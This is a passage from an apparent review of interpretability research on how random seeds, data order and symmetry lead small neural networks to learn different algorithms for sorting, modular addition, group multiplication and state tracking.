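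The pattern also appears in deeper models. Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from 50 seeds. When every layer started at the same scale, the models relied on two, three or all four attention layers, although one would have been enough. When the starting scale of the last three layers was halved, 14 of the 50 models used only the first layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while the models that used two or more layers succeeded.

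### The more complex method is not always better

In sorting, the method that uses more of the network also works on more inputs, but the opposite is true in minimum-finding. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer model to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some seeds again led to single-stage models and others to two-stage models, but the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

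The two groups fail on different inputs. Two-stage models do badly when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models cope better with these lists but have more trouble with repeated numbers. Suppose the smallest number has an attention score of $a_1$, and $n$ copies of the next smallest each have a score of $a_2$. For the smallest to receive more weight than all the copies together, the scores must satisfy

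$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad \text{or} \quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

With ten copies the margin must exceed 2.3, and with a hundred it must exceed 4.6. A second layer may help achieve this margin. It is less clear why two-stage models have trouble near the minimum. In both tasks, how well a method works on longer lists depends on whether the inputs it fails on become more common.

The third task was giving change by the greedy method. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the model should subtract the largest coin that fits at each step and report the remainders 6, 1 and 0. Models that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the link was weaker than in sorting. Many models also lost only part of their accuracy after the ablation, so for coins, "single-stage" and "two-stage" are better understood as ends of a range than as separate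 families of solutions.

### Data that fit two different rules

In the sorting task, every list has one correct answer. A 2025 experiment on groups instead trained networks on data that fit two different rules equally well. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, and its multiplication table lists every result. The networks saw only the entries on which the tables of two groups agree. They were not transformers like the sorting models. Each had a single hidden layer and took two elements as input.

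Both groups have 120 elements. In the first, $S_5$, the elements are all the rearrangements of five objects. The second, $A_5 \times \mathbb{Z}/2$, pairs each of the 60 even rearrangements (those that take an even number of swaps) with a switch that is off or on. The elements of $S_5$ can have the same kind of label, an even rearrangement $h$ and a switch $k$. The two operations are then

$$(h_1,k_1)\cdot(h_2,k_2) = (h_1h_2,\;k_1+k_2) \quad \text{in } A_5 \times \mathbb{Z}/2$$

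$$(h_1,k_1)\cdot(h_2,k_2) = (h_1\,\varphi^{k_1}(h_2),\;k_1+k_2) \quad \text{in } S_5$$

Here $\varphi$ is a fixed relabelling of the even rearrangements that applies only when the first switch is on. The groups give the same result in the half of cases where that switch is off and in some others, so the training data covered 7,920 of the 14,400 entries, or 55%.

Of 100 networks with different starting weights, about 90% learned neither group. They gave correct answers on the training data but did not complete the table by either group's rule. About 4% learned $S_5$ and 6% learned $A_5 \times \mathbb{Z}/2$. Each training step used the whole dataset, so data order could not vary and the networks differed only in their starting weights.

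The difference between 4% and 6% is too small to show a preference. A larger run did find one, using 10,000 smaller networks and a similar pair of groups with 24 elements each, $S_4$ and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}/2$. In that run, 6.5% of the networks learned $S_4$, 0.5% learned $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}/2$, and 93% learned neither. In another pair, only one group was commutative, meaning that the order of its elements doesn't matter, and it was the only one of the two that the networks learned. So even when the data fit two rules, networks with different seeds don't learn them equally often.

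The same starting weights always led to the same result here, so in a strict sense they determined it. But slight changes to the weights early in training could still lead to a different result. Making small random changes at successive points in training suggested that the outcome became stable only some way into the run, though well before it could be seen in the answers on unseen pairs.

### Data order alone can change the method

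The other part of the seed, the order of the training data, can also decide which algorithm a model learns. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the current arrangement after each one. Many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation reduce to the five-object version.

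One method that the models learned is the associative algorithm. It relies on the fact that moves can be combined in groups without changing the result:

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

The first layer combines neighbouring moves into pairs, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and after $l$ layers each position covers $2^l$ moves, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100 moves.

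The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the whole sequence as a shortcut. Every rearrangement is either odd or even, as in the group experiment, and the whole sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. A transformer can compute this in a few early layers. Three objects have six possible arrangements, three of each parity, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. The model then uses a procedure similar to the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining three.

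Li and colleagues told the two algorithms apart using activation patching and probes. In models that used the shortcut, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, before the full arrangement was available. They also had heads that attended mainly to odd moves. With three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd moves at 90% of sequence lengths, while no head in the associative model passed 4%. Li and colleagues caution that although each algorithm implies certain patterns, finding those patterns does not prove that a model runs exactly that algorithm.

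Both patterns appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the training data. These runs started from the same weights, taken from a language model trained on ordinary text. Two runs can therefore learn different solutions without having different starting weights.

Li and colleagues also varied the architecture, size and starting weights, with up to 12 data orders. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the methods. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already trained on text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Size made little difference. Li and colleagues based these counts on how each model's accuracy changed with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, not on a full analysis of each model.

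A suitable warm-up task could override these tendencies. Models that first learned to predict parity then used the parity method. This included Pythia models already trained on text, which would otherwise have favoured the associative method. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict artificial documents in which certain moves tended to occur together always learned the associative method. Training on gradually longer sequences had no clear effect. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative method and three learned the parity method.

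Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with the parity shortcut did. In the shortcut models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full arrangement, which suggests that the second part of the method is less reliable. These models shared a method but used different constants in it: with three objects, they grouped the six arrangements into three pairs, and the pairings differed from model to model.

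### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used far more seeds but did not examine the circuits. They trained 250 transformers at each model size to count from one number to another, and 200 at each size to add long numbers. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the data. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse with hints about each digit's position, and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

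At many sizes the scores formed two clusters: models that handled the longer inputs and models that did not. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right, which can exaggerate a split, as in sorting. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, a measure without a sharp threshold. By this measure, the two clusters remained clear on the addition task, but the failed models were more spread out on the counting task.

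Model size changed the odds of success. None of the one-layer counting models handled the longer sequences, whatever their width, although all were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. With two layers and a width of 512, about three quarters succeeded. In four-layer counting models, though, average accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased. It fell because a smaller share of models succeeded, even as the accuracy of the successful ones kept improving.

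These results show that different seeds can lead to sharply different behaviour, but not that the two clusters correspond to two algorithms. The failed models could share one inferior method, or each could fail in its own way. Huang and colleagues found a little evidence inside counting models. Only one of their ten seeds produced a model that could count over longer ranges, and that model was also the only one from which they could extract a program. In this kind of counting program, a table maps each number to the next, while attention handles the start and the end.

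The methods of the other nine remain unknown. Huang and colleagues also looked at six models, trained on various tasks, that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed at longer ones. When they required a program to match a model only at the training lengths, they could simplify three of the six but not the other three. This suggests that models that all fail at longer lengths can still differ considerably inside.

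## When are two different-looking circuits the same algorithm?

The two kinds of sorting model behaved differently on long lists, which is good evidence that they had learned different methods. Outputs don't provide this evidence for modular addition, because trained models can answer every possible question correctly. Researchers therefore have to compare the models' internals, and they have disagreed since 2023 about what those comparisons show.

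### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two methods that small transformers might use. Both begin by placing every number on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the number of hours and $k$ is the frequency. At $k = 1$ the numbers are in order around the circle, as on an ordinary clock. At $k = 2$ consecutive numbers are twice as far apart, so the sequence goes around twice.

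The Clock method is the Fourier strategy that investigators had already found in a small transformer. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For example, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). With $k = 1$, the hours are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, or hour 2. Adding the angles gives the same result, since 240° + 180° = 420°, a full turn plus 60°.

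An attention head can do this multiplication because it multiplies the vector it moves from one token by a weight it computes from another. An MLP layer cannot directly multiply two of its inputs.

The Pizza method avoids the multiplication. It averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the result. The midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

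For 8 and 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). Its angle is 210°, and doubling that gives 420°, which is 60° again. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, but its midpoint is at 30°. The midpoints for each answer lie along a line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices.

A network can approximately double an angle using absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. An MLP layer computes these easily, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For 8 and 6, the new horizontal coordinate is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. Turning the midpoint by 45° and repeating the calculation gives a vertical coordinate of 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, so the nearest hour is 2.

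For each possible answer $c$, the two methods produce these logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 8 and 6 it is cos 30° = 0.87, so the signal for the answer is almost at full strength. For opposite points it is zero. A single Pizza circuit therefore cannot distinguish 8 and 2 from 7 and 1, because both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their answers are 10 and 8.

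Using several frequencies solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but numbers 29 apart are nearly opposite at $k = 1$, where their weight is only 0.03. At $k = 2$ their weight is almost 1.

### The evidence for two methods

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add on a 59-hour clock. Model B had ordinary attention. They fixed Model A's attention weights at a constant, so its attention layer could add the two inputs but not multiply them.

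In the Pizza method, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect on a logit. In the Clock method, the effect of a small change to $a$ depends on $b$. To test for this difference, Zhong and colleagues computed the gradient of a logit with respect to each embedding and took the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The average was 0.99 in Model A and 0.33 in Model B.

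They also measured whether the logit of the correct answer depends on $a - b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. Their score, distance irrelevance, divides the typical spread of these logits among input pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the logits depend almost entirely on $a - b$. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

The contrast was clearer with all but one circle removed from Model A's embeddings. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the model's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The reduced model answered 32.8% of the questions correctly and failed completely at particular values of $a - b$. Model B's accuracy did not depend on $a - b$.

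Because Model A could not multiply through attention, some of this difference was built in. Zhong and colleagues therefore also trained models between the two extremes. They mixed the learned attention matrix $M$ with a matrix $J$ of ones:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J$$

At a width of 128, the measurements changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. In wider models this happened at a higher $\alpha$, probably because extra width helps the MLP more than attention. At a width of 1,024, a transformer with fully ordinary attention ($\alpha = 1$) met the definition of a Pizza, though finding one took several tries.

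These experiments mostly show an effect of architecture rather than of the seed. They also leave out many models. Only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had embeddings that passed a strict test of circularity, as did 6% to 12% of models with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the study of these models' methods for later work.

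### A Pizza model with Clock-like outputs

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP layer doubles the angle by checking its outputs for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the layer does it. In a model with constant attention, each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, set by its phase $\phi$. Its weight on answer $c$ is a wave with twice that phase. With enough neurons at evenly spread phases, their sum approaches an integral:

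$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. In the most closely studied model, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Of 151 models trained from different seeds, 100 had the same main frequency in each neuron's input and output. In those 100 models, 82% of the frequency circuits had errors below 10%.

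The outputs of the main model were a puzzle. It had constant attention and doubled angles in the Pizza way, but the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second signal. Neurons tuned to frequency $k$ also respond slightly at $2k$, and this adds a term to the logits proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

For opposite points, $w(a-b)$ is 180°, so the first factor, with its minus sign, equals +1. The second signal is therefore strongest where the main Pizza signal vanishes, and the total depends much less on $a - b$. A model can thus use the Pizza method internally and still produce logits close to the Clock formula, so a test based on the outputs alone may misclassify it.

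### Both as remainder arithmetic

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem lets us replace a sum on a large clock with sums on smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify every number. For 8 + 6, dividing each number by 3 leaves remainders 2 and 0, so the answer has remainder 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 2, so the answer again has remainder 2 and must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both sets. Sets like these, whose members differ by multiples of a fixed number, are called cosets.

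On a 12-hour clock, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three hours, so it can peak only at 2, 5, 8 and 11, which form a coset. On a 59-hour clock, no wave repeats exactly within one turn, because 59 is prime, but a wave can nearly repeat. Model A used frequency 17, and since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, numbers that are 7 apart sit next to each other on the circle for that frequency. If the right answer is 2, it scores 1 at this frequency and 9 scores 0.99. At frequency 3, which Model A also used, 9 scores −0.62. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of candidates, an approximate coset, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

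McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the number of hours on the clock. By their formula, four random frequencies on a 59-hour clock have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum logit. For 590 hours, six are enough. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in trained networks of several architectures. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks kept their accuracy under many training settings. On a 66-hour clock, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

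These results are good evidence that many kinds of adders combine waves of a few frequencies, but weaker evidence for remainder arithmetic in particular, because any neuron that responds as a wave is by definition active on an approximate coset, as noted in the proof. The scheme also leaves open how a network computes the waves of $a + b$, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues accept this and compare the two circuits to implementations of one search algorithm, one using a linked list and the other a queue. Their account therefore describes the networks at a more general level than the 2023 claim and does not contradict it.

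### The shape of the representations

A second paper from largely the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention use the same internal representation, and that the pure Clock does not occur in practice.

They treated all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. Each pair $(a, b)$ gives a list of inputs to these neurons, which can be read as the coordinates of a point. On a 59-hour clock there are 3,481 such points. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock method requires, the points would form a circle. If it had averaged the embeddings, they would fill a disc. If the network kept the two angles separate, they would form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

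The shape depends on the neurons' phases. Suppose that each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If both have the same phase $\phi$, then

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

For any $\phi$, the neuron receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so the inputs to the whole group form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus. Neurons of this kind cannot produce a circle.

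Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two simpler networks without attention. One simpler network adds the embeddings, which forces a disc, and the other concatenates them, which allows a torus. The paper's main text gives a total of 703 one-layer networks, but the appendix gives 703 of each kind.

To compare phases, they recorded the pair $(a, b)$ at which each neuron was most active. If the phases match, these pairs lie near the diagonal $a = b$. They measured the distance between two collections of pairs with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. It was 0.03 between transformers with constant and ordinary attention, and 0.17 between ordinary attention and the side-by-side networks. The 0.03 difference was still statistically significant.

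They also compared the shapes using Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). For this comparison, they trained each architecture with 100 random seeds at each of three depths. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs and the side-by-side networks had tori. Circles appeared in later layers. The most direct evidence comes from the published 2023 Clock and Pizza models. In one frequency group from each model, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and both shapes were discs.

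This is strong evidence against the original description of Model B. Its attention layer does not pass a finished sum of angles to the MLP. The trained networks therefore differ less than the Clock and Pizza labels imply, even though the two methods are different in theory.

However, the reply does not show that the networks are identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the 2023 measurements on their own networks, gradient symmetry still separated constant from ordinary attention on average, with a discrepancy of 0.78, though many individual networks overlapped. With ordinary attention, some neurons also received a wave in $a + b$, which requires multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak nonlinearity. Networks with ordinary attention may therefore be mostly Pizza with a little Clock, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that such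 hybrids exist. The new networks were also trained with different settings from the 2023 networks, which could have changed the mixture.

The argument that the torus belongs to the same family is less convincing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that a disc is a linear projection of a torus, and conclude that all the networks use one class of shapes. But the projection loses information, because every pair has its own point on the torus and all opposite pairs share a single point on the disc. A researcher who cares about this loss could reasonably count the two as different methods.

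### Two descriptions of the same networks

Researchers have also disagreed about how trained networks multiply elements of a group, such as $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five objects. In this case they trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer and no attention.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used representation theory to explain how networks combine rearrangements. The theory turns each rearrangement $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that combining rearrangements becomes multiplying matrices. The network would then score each answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$. The Clock method is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. The paper found that networks consistently used circuits from this family, but which ones a given run learned was arbitrary.

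In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up with 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the simplest case, which tracks only whether a rearrangement is odd or even. Instead, nearly every neuron's response to each input was almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. For example, a neuron might give nearly the same value to all rearrangements that put object 4 first. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

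*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a structure that explains both observations. Each rearrangement of four objects can be represented by a matrix that moves the corners of a tetrahedron onto one another. A neuron that measures how far one corner lands along a fixed direction can take only four values, one for each place where the corner can land. The rearrangements that send the corner to the same place form a coset, so the neuron is computed from the representation and is also constant on cosets.

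Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For $S_5$ the proof ran three times faster than a full check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get useful guarantees from either earlier explanation alone. Their explanation therefore improves on both, but it remains unproven for more than half of the networks.

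The choice of description also affects how many solutions researchers count. Stander and colleagues found circuits for one subgroup that matched different representations in different runs. These would be different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' account, but they are the same circuit under the coset account.

### Algorithmic cores

All these comparisons began with a guess about the method the models use. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tries to compare models without such a guess by looking for the smallest part of the activation space needed for a task.

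Let each row of $H$ hold a model's centred activations at one layer for one input, and let the rows of $J$ record how its outputs would respond to small changes in those activations. Schiffman computes the singular value decomposition

$$HJ^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how much the outputs respond. The top few directions, mapped back into activation space, span the algorithmic core. The next step is ablation. If $P$ projects onto the core, then replacing an activation $h$ with $Ph$ keeps only the core, which tests whether it is sufficient. Replacing $h$ with $h - Ph$ removes the core, which tests whether it is necessary.

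Schiffman matches cores between runs using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds combinations of the coordinates in one core that vary together with combinations in the other, so the choice of axes doesn't affect the result.

The simplest test used a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the current one. Three one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds on a chain with four tokens, each had a three-dimensional core inside a 64-dimensional space. The cores passed both ablation tests. They lay at angles of 75° to 90° to each other, with an overlap of only 0.02 to 0.04, but their canonical correlations were about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix to the change from one step to the next in each core. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how the influence of earlier tokens fades, matched those of the true chain.

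The ablations show that the models depend on very little of their activation space. The matches between cores are weaker evidence of a shared circuit than they look. A model needs only the current token to predict the next one, and any four points that span three dimensions can be mapped linearly onto any other four that span three dimensions. Two models that encode the current token as four such points would therefore reach a correlation near 1 and nearly the right eigenvalues, whatever circuits they used.

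Schiffman's second test used three two-layer transformers that add on a 53-hour clock. Their cores formed at about epoch 800, when the models grokked, jumping late in training from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones. Schiffman then fitted a matrix describing how the core changes when the sum goes up by 1. After grokking, its eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, so the matrix is a set of rotations. All three models had rotations, but at different frequencies. Schiffman found this structure with a method that does not assume waves. The method probably cannot distinguish Clock from Pizza, since both end with a vector whose direction turns by a fixed angle when the sum increases by 1.

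The size of a core also changed without any change in accuracy. Schiffman continued training to 20,000 epochs with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. Without weight decay after grokking, they stayed compact. The cores grew because the models used more frequencies, approaching the maximum of 26. A penalty on squared weights is smaller when the same total strength is spread across more frequencies. One frequency with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1, while four with a strength of ¼ each have a total penalty of 4 × 1/16 = ¼. The number of dimensions needed to solve the task hardly changed, but a researcher had to remove many more to break it. Two models that use the same method can therefore have cores of very different sizes because one trained for longer.

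### What a claim of difference has to specify

Whether two circuits are the same algorithm depends on the level of description, as with Sun and Toneva's sorting methods. Clock and Pizza both fit the description "combine waves of several frequencies", but only Clock fits "multiply the coordinates". Anyone claiming that two runs learned different algorithms therefore has to specify the level of description and a test at that level.

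Circuits that run the same algorithm can still differ in ways that matter. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained fully connected networks to do arithmetic on a 31-hour clock. With standard training, the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer carried the computation. When every neuron received a learning signal of equal size, the number rose to 254, but the networks used the same wave-based method. Seeds had little effect on the number. Networks with spread-out circuits tolerated the loss of random neurons better, while those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast. Sager and colleagues call the algorithm the same, but the circuits are different solutions for a researcher who wants to remove neurons from a network.

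For two clock-face adders A and B, claims at different levels need different tests:

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | B spreads the work over more neurons than A | Delete random neurons and compare the loss of accuracy |
| Constants | A and B use different frequencies | Measure the waves in the embeddings and remove them one at a time |
| Intermediate steps | A multiplies its inputs, while B averages them | Fix the attention weights at a constant. A should fail and B should not |
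| Overall scheme | A combines waves, while B does something else | Replace the neurons with fitted waves. A should still work and B should not |

By these standards, the evidence supports a common overall scheme for the adders with circular embeddings, but not dividing them cleanly into two groups by their intermediate steps. Networks with ordinary attention seem to both average and multiply their inputs, to varying degrees. The models without circular embeddings could still use a different scheme.

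## What can symmetry explain, and what can it not?

Symmetry can explain why clock-face adders that share a method often use different frequencies. If relabelling the hours turns one trained model into another that is equally good, training favours neither, and the random details of each run determine which one it produces. Differences in how sorting models handle long lists need another explanation, because no relabelling turns one kind of model into the other.

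### Rotated boards and swapped heads

A symmetry of the task is a change to the inputs and answers that preserves the rules. A tic-tac-toe board has eight: four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections. If the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, a quarter turn clockwise sends 1 to 3 and 9 to 7, and leaves 5 in place. A game that begins 1, 5, 9 becomes one that begins 3, 5, 7, and the new game is still legal and has the same winner. Relabelling tokens can also be a symmetry. Doubling every number on a 59-hour clock turns 8 + 6 = 14 into 16 + 12 = 28, which is also correct.

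A symmetry of the architecture is a change to the weights that preserves the output on every input, whatever the task. For example, a layer with eight heads gives the same output for all 8! = 40,320 orders of its heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) shows that coordinates can move between heads only when whole heads swap. In a layer with two heads, each four coordinates wide, the eight coordinates also have 40,320 orders, but only 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152 of them preserve the layer's output, because each head's coordinates can be in any of 24 orders and the two heads can swap. The other orders mix coordinates from different heads.

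The invertible changes inside a head, such as rotating its query and key coordinates together, are continuous. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) contrasts them with head swaps, which only relabel identical parts. Rotations produce a continuous path of equivalent weights with the same loss. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) removes this ambiguity by describing each head with the products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_OW_V$, which these changes do not affect. It also points out that a head can split into two heads with the same attention pattern, one contributing a share $\alpha$ of the output and the other $1-\alpha$. One model may therefore use one head where another uses two, even though both compute the same function.

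Some architectures have fewer of these symmetries. Li and Shen give the example of RoPE, a common way to encode position. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position, so most ways of mixing the coordinates would change the attention scores.

### How a board symmetry changes the weights

A board symmetry $g$ also acts on a model's weights. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of square $i$, and $o_i$ the row of the output matrix that produces its logit. The rotated model has

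$$e'_{g(i)} = e_i, \qquad o'_{g(i)} = o_i$$

and keeps all its other weights. If the original model gives square 2 a logit of 2.1 after the moves 1 and 5, the rotated model gives square 6 a logit of 2.1 after the moves 3 and 5.

Swapping two attention heads never changes a model's answers, but rotating the board can. If a model wrongly allows some move after squares 1 and 5 are played, its rotated copy makes the corresponding mistake after squares 3 and 5. The two models have the same average loss only if both games are equally common in the data.

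Swapping the players is only an approximate symmetry of tic-tac-toe, because the first player can make five moves and the second only four. Swapping the marks on a full board would give five noughts and four crosses, which no legal game produces. The first player also has a large advantage, winning 131,184 of the 255,168 possible games, while the second wins 77,904. Similarly, only four of the eight board symmetries of Othello are exact, because a quarter turn reverses the colours of the four starting discs and black always moves first.

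A finite training sample also breaks the board symmetry. Every complete game of tic-tac-toe has at least five moves, and no rotation or reflection leaves five squares in place, so the games form 31,896 sets of eight different versions. A random sample of 80% of the games contains all eight versions for only about 17% of these sets ($0.8^8$), so rotating the model changes its training loss slightly.

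*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) uses the term distributional symmetry breaking for data that lack a symmetry of the task. It proves that this doesn't affect a network with the symmetry built into its architecture, because gradient descent makes the same updates whether the data contain one version of each example or all of them. An ordinary transformer can be affected, but adding the missing versions to its training data would restore the symmetry.

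### A model with two mirror-image solutions

Symmetry breaking is the process by which training, starting near a symmetric state, ends in one of several equivalent but less symmetric solutions. A model with two weights is enough to show it. The model multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and has to learn to return the input unchanged, so it needs $uv = 1$. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$$

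When gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1-uv)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = (1-uv)\,u$$

Adding the two equations gives the rate for the sum $s = u + v$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (1-uv)\,s$$

This rate is proportional to $s$, so $s$ can grow or shrink but never change sign. Training ends with two positive weights, such as (1, 1), if $s$ starts positive, and two negative weights, such as (−1, −1), if it starts negative. The starting weights alone determine which solution training reaches, and both solutions compute the same function.

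Replacing $(u, v)$ with $(-v, -u)$ keeps the product $uv$ and reverses the sign of $s$. This reflection across the line $s = 0$ swaps the two solutions. A run that starts exactly on this line, for example at (0.3, −0.3), never reaches either solution. Both weights shrink towards zero, and the loss never falls below ½.

*On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) proves the general rule behind this failure. If gradient descent minimises a function with a symmetry and starts at a point that shares it, every later point shares it too. The proof assumes that the symmetry preserves distances, as rotations, reflections and swaps do. The paper applies the rule to reconstructing training images, but it also holds for weights.

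Starting slightly off the line is enough. While both weights are small, $uv$ is close to zero and $ds/dt \approx s$, so $s$ grows exponentially and takes a time of order $\ln(1/|s_0|)$ to reach a normal size. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, $uv$ reaches ½ at a time of about $\ln(2/|s_0|)$, which is 5.3 for $s_0 = 0.01$ and 9.9 for $s_0 = 0.0001$. Starting a hundred times closer to the line takes less than twice as long, but the loss barely changes for most of that time.

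Attention heads follow the same rule. Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, note that if all the heads in a layer start with identical weights and training has no randomness, they stay identical, so the layer in effect has one head. They count both random batches and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) as randomness that could separate the heads. Dropout can separate them because it may affect one head and not another, but random batches should not be enough, since every head receives the same batch and therefore the same update.

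### Why every copy is equally likely

Suppose that a symmetry $g$ turns the weights $\theta$ into $g\theta$, and that one training step turns $\theta$ into $F(\theta)$. The copies of a solution are equally likely under three conditions. The starting weights $g\theta_0$ must be as likely as $\theta_0$, the data must give both the same loss, and the optimiser must satisfy $F(g\theta) = gF(\theta)$. After $T$ steps,

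$$F^T(g\theta_0) = g\,F^T(\theta_0)$$

so the run from $g\theta_0$ is the mirror image of the run from $\theta_0$ at every step. The two starts are equally likely, and therefore so are the two results. If training reaches some solution or one of its copies with probability $q$, and the orbit contains $n$ copies, each copy has probability $q/n$.

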